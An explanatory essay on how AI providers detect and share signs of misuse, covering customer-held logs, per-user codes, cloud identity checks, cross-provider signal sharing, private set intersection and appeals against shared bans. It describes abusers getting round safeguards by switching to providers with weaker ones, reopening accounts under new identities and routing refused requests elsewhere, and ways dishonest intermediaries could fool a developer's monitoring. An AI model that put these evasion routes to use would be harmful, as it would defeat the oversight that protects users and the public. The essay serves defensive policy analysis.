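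On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites the need to detect espionage campaigns and repeated jailbreak attempts. By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read these conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

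That was not enough for many regulated businesses. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. This is too broad a claim about the GDPR, which lets a company use a contractor to store personal data under suitable terms, though client contracts and professional rules can be stricter. Businesses also told Anthropic that having one more company hold their data meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts.

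In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a broader rollout in September.

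### Letting the customer hold the data

Anthropic announced its own solution in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company consulted more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. While they waited for the solution, eligible organisations could use the Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their own internal business applications.

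Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the record of prompts and answers goes into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own key. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this record for signs of serious misuse, such as an attempt to develop a cyberattack over several sessions or a sudden change that suggests a stolen key. If they find something, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates it using the stored conversations. Neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud provider's can read those conversations.

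In late November 2026, Anthropic launched the system, which lets enterprise customers keep the data themselves (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). It is in public beta for eligible organisations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). They can use it on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft's platform is due later. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the safeguards and the data stays within Amazon's systems. The 30-day rule still applies by default to everyone else (Anthropic, *Covered Models*).

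Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for storage and lose some features. For example, they can't submit new work to Anthropic's batch service, which processes large jobs in the background. Customers also have to investigate the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they now need to staff this work. A small law firm may not have the people for this that a large bank already has.

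The design works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a hospital's key, or an AI agent breaks into a database that nobody told it to touch, the hospital wants to know and can act faster than Anthropic. Its staff can also tell whether an alarming request was part of an authorised test.

But if the customer is the abuser, the alert goes to the abuser. Anthropic still screens each request in real time and can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse, but it may have little evidence of a pattern. It relies mainly on choosing carefully who is eligible. OpenAI's design instead sends a narrow safety signal to OpenAI, also without the underlying text. OpenAI could then act against a dishonest customer, but its staff couldn't read the evidence, and a wrongly accused customer might have to hand over confidential conversations to prove its innocence.

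Sending the alert to the customer also doesn't settle who should receive it when that customer has customers of its own. If Briefwell used the system, its security team would get the alert about Nadia and have access to her clients' contracts, so her work would be confidential from Anthropic but not from Briefwell. Anthropic says some products built on Claude may offer zero data retention to their own business customers, and that it is working to support such products in the new system.

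### Reaching the intermediary's users

A developer could ask the intermediary to pass on each user's identity. This would let Anthropic check Nadia against the people it has banned, but it would reveal which lawyer is working on which matter. It would also give Anthropic a list of Briefwell's customers, which Briefwell may not want a potential competitor to have. A dishonest intermediary could supply false names.

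The intermediary could instead send a stable code for each user. Anthropic has a beta version of this, documented in its *Create User Profile*. A company that builds on Claude can create a profile for each of its users, or for each business it resells access to, and attach the profile's code to every request. Anthropic can then recognise that the ten harmful requests came from one person without learning that person's name. It could ask Briefwell to act against that user or, if it had the means, block the code without affecting the other 1,999 users.

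The profile may also include a name, a country, or a hash of a name or email address. A hash is a scrambled version that is always the same for the same input, so two platforms that hashed Nadia's email address in the same way would send matching hashes. The match could reveal that a user banned on one platform had moved to another. Hashing protects her privacy less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

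These details are all optional, and Anthropic records them "as the platform states them". A dishonest intermediary could therefore make one abuser look like many people, which would undo the benefit of judging a user's history. An implausible number of codes might expose this. If a company with 2,000 subscribers sent 30,000 codes a month, its records would be wrong or it would be hiding something. Codes also don't stop an abuser from opening several accounts with an honest intermediary that doesn't check for this.

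Direct verification is harder for the intermediary to falsify. Anthropic lets some companies create a link that sends the customer behind a profile to Anthropic's verification portal. Anthropic can then check the documents itself and attach its approval to the profile. The intermediary could still let other people send requests under an approved customer's code, much as someone can rent out a verified account. Direct checks also reveal the most about users, so they make more sense for penetration testers than for everyone who uses contract software.

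A developer could also make the intermediary responsible by contract for checking its users, keeping records and banning abusers, and have an auditor inspect its work. The developer would not normally learn anything about individual users, and the auditor would see only a sample. If 1% of an intermediary's accounts are fraudulent, an auditor who examines 100 accounts chosen at random has about a 63% chance of including at least one fraudulent account (1 − 0.99^100). If the intermediary chooses the accounts, the chance may be close to zero. An auditor could learn more by signing up unannounced as an ordinary customer and seeing what the intermediary allows.

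Limits on what an intermediary may resell, such as Anthropic's ban on unconstrained security products, require no information about users. They also make products less useful, since a hospital's security team, for example, can't ask follow-up questions. A dishonest company could win approval for a fixed scanner and then let customers prompt the model. A test purchase might reveal this, and so might comparing the prompts, because a scanner's prompts resemble each other much more than people's do. But a developer can't compare prompts that it doesn't keep or never receives.

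For ordinary software, a stable code for each user seems the best compromise. It takes away little of users' privacy and makes a ban much more precise, as long as the intermediary is honest. If the intermediary is dishonest, the developer needs evidence that the intermediary doesn't control, such as the developer's own identity checks and test purchases.

### Customer checks for cloud computing

The customer checks that governments have considered are mostly for raw computing power, which people can use to train or run their own models. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that sell computing power to identify customers who develop advanced AI. Ansari writes that their proposal treats cloud access as a chokepoint, the way money-laundering rules treat banks. Heim and other researchers later argued that cloud companies could also keep records,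 verify what customers report and enforce rules.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that was much broader in one respect, because it covered foreign customers of American cloud companies whether or not they worked on AI. The companies would have had to verify those customers' identities, including the real owners of a business, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, a "know your customer's customer" requirement. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

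The proposal would have done little about people like Nadia, even if she and Briefwell were both foreign. It covered services on which customers can run software of their own choosing, such as a rented server. Amazon would have had to identify Briefwell, but Briefwell probably wouldn't have had to identify anyone, because it sells finished software. A company that offered only answers from its own model would probably have been exempt too.

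The rule was based on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the one on identity checks in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed the one on reporting AI training in 2023. The department hadn't finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

Congress has focused on a different gap, which is that export controls can stop a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip but not necessarily from renting the same chip in a data centre abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for this kind of remote access. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which did not pass the Senate, and another in January 2026. The second version had not become law by June, when the department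 ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models.

Cloud and hosting companies objected to the cost of the 2024 proposal. An identity check is cheap, perhaps $2, but a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too. It also has to help legitimate customers who are wrongly rejected, and it loses some who give up. These costs are hardest on small companies. If compliance staff cost $300,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a hosting company that takes in $3 million, but negligible for AWS, which takes in more than $100 billion. Foreign customers who dislike the checks can also move to a provider outside the United States, and the American provider then loses both their business and any evidence of misuse.

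Egan and Heim's narrower proposal largely avoids the privacy objection because very few customers rent enough chips to train an advanced model, and a cloud company can identify them from its billing records without reading their data. But the case for monitoring what customers do with finished models is getting stronger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend governing the cloud as well as the model, partly because customers can add tools and computing power that the developer never tested the model with.

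A threshold for requests to a finished model is much harder to design. Ansari points out that requests arrive in huge numbers, often from software, and that monitoring each one intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. The 100 requests in Redwood Research's example might cost a few dollars, which wouldn't stand out on a bill, so a cloud company would have to examine what its customers were asking to find them.

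## Sharing signs of abuse between providers

A model developer and its cloud partner have a contract under which one can ask the other about a suspicious customer, but competing developers usually don't. If Anthropic bans a fraudster, he can open an account with OpenAI or Google the same day, and neither will know about the ban unless Anthropic tells them.

### Abusers who use several providers

In 2024 OpenAI shut down a covert propaganda operation it called A2Z. The same actor also used Claude, as OpenAI learned from a report Anthropic published the following year. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this a striking example of how such actors "can hop between models". The actor may have used both services from the start, so the ban didn't necessarily drive it to Claude.

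Other abusers do use several models at once. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude to write the conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and create portraits. Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible within any single exchange, and the companies supplying the other models saw even less of it. A criminal service called Xanthorox advertised its own private AI, but Google found it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model.

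Some abusers choose a provider because its safeguards are weaker. Staff at the Chinese laboratory Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic observed that they switched expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Telling other companies about an abuser doesn't always help. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and the authorities. The operator was back on Claude within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. A list of the old accounts would have been little use to another provider, since even Anthropic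 couldn't keep the operator out.

### What AI companies already exchange

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. All its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Amazon and Meta had also joined the Forum by May 2026.

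The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers flaws in safeguards (such as jailbreaks), attempts to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve monitoring or test a model, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and developed guidance on dual-use prompts. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures.

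This arrangement seems better suited to protecting models than to tracking people. Members may share information about the people behind an attack, but the Forum hasn't reported that they exchange lists of banned users. A romance fraudster who pays for an account and never attempts a jailbreak might not fit any of the categories. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies also use the Forum to detect distillation.

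The membership also leaves large gaps. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks used models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI, none of which was among the six members in May. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other AI companies.

Anthropic also shares information directly. In February 2026 it said it was giving technical indicators of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In the dating-app case it gave Apple and Google details about the apps' publishers, and it published web domains and a server address that anyone could check. OpenAI shared indicators with unnamed partners after banning several accounts that it linked to one Russian-speaking malware developer. Neither company has described an agreement governing these exchanges or said how many accounts the recipients closed as a result.

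Anthropic joined another industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT members share hashes of terrorist images and videos, which help a company recognise a known propaganda video but not a new chatbot conversation.

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and other companies. The playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, so it would be of little help with a banned fraudster. It isn't publicly clear how often AI companies have used it. A 2015 law gives companies some legal protection when they share signs of a cyberattack, although Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

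### Lantern and the rule of review

Companies fighting child sexual exploitation have gone much further. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023 after a two-year pilot. According to its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, a company that finds abuse acts on its own platform, reports any crime to the authorities and uploads a "signal" labelled with the type and severity of the abuse. Other companies can check whether the signal matches anything on their own services. If it does, their staff review the account or content under their own rules before taking any action, including a ban.

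In 2024, 48% of new signals were web addresses, 34% were hashes of images or videos, and 18% were account details such as usernames and email addresses. There were also 367 keywords and prompts for generative AI.

The yearly figures come from the Tech Coalition's reports and running totals, with the 2023 column and the exact number of signals in 2025 worked out by subtraction:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
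|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 26 | 31 |
| Signals uploaded | 768,044 (including the pilot) | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Accounts acted on | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses removed or blocked | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content removed | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

These actions are in addition to any that the company that uploaded the signal had already taken. The number of signals is a poor measure of what the programme achieves. It more than tripled in 2025, growth that the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* emphasises, but the number of accounts acted on fell by more than two thirds. The outcome data are also incomplete, since only ten companies reported outcomes in 2024.

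One small trial shows why it matters to review shared usernames before banning accounts. A platform noticed that offenders were directing people to particular usernames on a second platform, and it shared those usernames with that platform. The second platform investigated them and acted on 73.5%. Automatic bans would also have removed the rest, who weren't necessarily innocent but against whom the second platform hadn't found enough evidence.

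By mid-2026 Lantern had 35 participants, including OpenAI, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. Banks and payment companies can receive relevant signals but not contribute them. Participants must train their staff, give users a way to appeal and pass an annual compliance check, which one company failed in 2024. Signals expire after a set period. Companies removed 21,504 signals in 2024, but this total includes both expired signals and mistakes, so it doesn't show the error rate.

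BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights, noted that signals can include a person's name, date of birth and contact details. It recommended an advisory board and quality checks, and suggested looking into outside audits. A shared database can also attract requests from people it wasn't built for. Three participants told the Tech Coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to Lantern.

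Shared signals would be harder to review in a general programme for AI misuse than in Lantern. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal almost everywhere, and any company can recognise a copy from its hash, whereas a request for exploit code may be legitimate. The rule that companies review shared signals before acting on them is therefore even more important for AI companies.

### What is worth sharing

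This is a rough ranking of what providers could share to catch abusers who move between them:

| Information | Usefulness (1 = most useful) | Privacy risk (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack patterns | 1 | 1 |
| Addresses of servers and websites | 3 | 2 |
| Hashed payment or contact details | 2 | 3 |
| Names | 4 | 4 |

An attack pattern might be the typical sequence of requests in a fraud, or the wording of a jailbreak. It can expose an abuser who is using a completely new identity, such as the operator of the virologists' platform. It doesn't have to mention anyone, but a company should still remove private details from any example prompts.

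The IP address of a criminal's server is useful to share until the criminal switches servers. Home and mobile IP addresses are riskier to share, because a family or thousands of a phone company's customers may use the same one.

A payment card or phone number is better evidence than an email address that two accounts belong to the same person. But hashing protects phone numbers even less than it protects email addresses, because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers and one modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

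Names rank last among the signs providers might share because most AI accounts have no verified name, and unrelated people often have the same one. The name on an account may also belong to a victim of identity theft. Anthropic found a criminal group that stole documents and verified sessions from people who thought they were completing an ordinary identity check. If a provider put those people's names on a shared list, it would punish the victims.

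### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common while hiding the rest. Suppose Firm A and Firm B want to compare the payment cards of users they have banned for fraud. One common method works like this:

1. Both firms use the same public formula to turn each card number into another number, so the same card always gives the same result.
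2. Each firm chooses a secret number. It raises each entry on its list to the power of its secret, divides by an agreed prime number and keeps only the remainder.
3. The firms exchange these scrambled lists. With large enough numbers, neither can work backwards to the other's cards.
4. Firm B scrambles A's list a second time with its own secret and returns it in the same order. Firm A does the same to B's list.
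5. Firm A looks for numbers that appear on both doubly scrambled lists and tells B which of its entries matched.

The method works because the order of the two secrets doesn't matter: (*x*^*a*)^*b* = (*x*^*b*)^*a*. Here is a tiny example in which A's secret is 3, B's secret is 5 and the prime is 47:

| Card | Starting number | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first card | 3 | 27 | 42 |
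| A's second card | 6 | 28 | 2 |
| B's first card | 3 | 8 | 42 |
| B's second card | 9 | 17 | 25 |

The firms learn that they both banned the user of the first card. They learn only that the other two cards exist, because each firm can see how long the other's list is. Real systems use far larger numbers, which make the secrets practically impossible to guess. Google has used a related technique since 2019 to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords.

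To catch people who moved to provider B after provider A banned them, B would compare A's banned users with its own current customers. The firms can set up the comparison so that only B sees the matches and A doesn't learn who B's customers are.

A dishonest firm could still find out whom the other had banned by adding thousands of guessed phone numbers to its list, so the firms would need an auditor and limits on list length. The method also misses anyone who gets a new card, and it can't show whether the original ban was justified.

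### How one mistake becomes five

Suppose five providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of their users, and all of them honour one another's bans. If their mistakes are independent, an innocent person who uses all five has about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999^5) of losing access everywhere. Among ten million such people, about 49,900 would lose access. Without sharing, roughly the same number would lose an account, but nearly all of them could keep using the other four providers.

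In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a security researcher who alarms one provider may also alarm the others. If all five providers wrongly banned exactly the same people, 0.1% would be locked out everywhere whether or not the providers shared bans. Sharing bans therefore does the most harm when providers make different mistakes, which is also when another provider's independent judgement would be most useful.

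Lantern's rule that a shared signal only starts a review would greatly reduce the damage. Suppose each review wrongly upholds 10% of the mistaken bans. About 4,990 of the ten million people would be locked out everywhere if the other four providers always reached the same conclusion, and about five if they judged independently. The real number would probably be in between, since the reviewers would see some of the same evidence.

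If company B bans someone because company A did, A may later mistake B's ban for independent evidence that it was right. If A then reverses its decision on appeal, B's ban will also remain in place unless A tells B about the correction. Companies should therefore record with each shared signal which company first made the accusation and what that company saw for itself.

### What the law allows

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals about whom to serve. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. An agreement among AI companies to shut out anyone accused of distillation could resemble that boycott. But in 1925 the court had allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers who cheated on contracts, partly because each company remained free to decide what to do.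 So letting each provider decide for itself is legally safer, as well as fairer to users. The Frontier Model Forum says its system ensures compliance with competition law but hasn't explained how.

The EU's GDPR recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate reason to use personal data. A company must still share only what it needs to, normally tell the people concerned, and correct mistakes. The law also limits decisions that software makes alone when they have serious effects. Hashing an email address doesn't remove these duties if the recipient can match the hash to one of its own customers.

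A company risks a defamation claim if it wrongly tells others that someone is a criminal. Many legal systems protect an honest warning between parties with a common interest, but a company can lose that protection if it acts maliciously or spreads the accusation too widely. It is safer to report that an account sent 400 phishing emails on a particular day than to call its owner a fraudster. Section 314(b) gives American banks specific protection from lawsuits, but it doesn't cover AI companies that exchange lists of abusive users.

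### Blacklists and the right to appeal

The most serious objection to shared bans is that they could exclude people from work. In 2009 Britain's data-protection regulator found a secret database of more than 3,200 construction workers, which over 40 companies had used to vet job applicants. Some files recorded trade-union activity or complaints about safety. Workers couldn't challenge entries they didn't know about, and some went years without steady work. A freelance programmer banned by every leading AI company might struggle to compete with people who still had access, and might never learn which company's ban had led to the others.

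Expiry dates on shared entries would limit how long a mistake could last. An entry for a server's address might expire after a month and one for a card used for fraud after a year, while entries for attempts to cause mass death might last longer. A patient abuser could wait for an entry to expire, but providers would still have their own monitoring.

A provider should also tell users when it has shared a signal about them. The notice could warn an abuser, but the ban has usually done that already, and the provider can name the type of violation without revealing how it detected it. A delay would be reasonable during an investigation of a spy group or a planned attack.

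Cifas, a British organisation that runs a shared fraud database, shows that appeals are practical. People can ask to see their entries, which generally last up to six years. They can complain to the company that made the entry, then to Cifas, and in many cases to the independent Financial Ombudsman. Under Cifas' rules, members must not reject someone solely because of an entry. If all 49,900 innocent people in the example appealed and each case took half an hour, reviewing them would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 14 people. Guilty users would appeal too, but five large AI companies could afford several times that number of reviewers.

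An independent reviewer, rather than the company that made the accusation, should make the final decision, especially if the accused works for a competitor. The reviewer would usually have to read the conversations behind the ban, so users should be able to choose whether to send their case for review. For accounts with zero data retention, there may be no conversations to read, and a provider that can't show its evidence to a reviewer shouldn't ask other companies to act on it.
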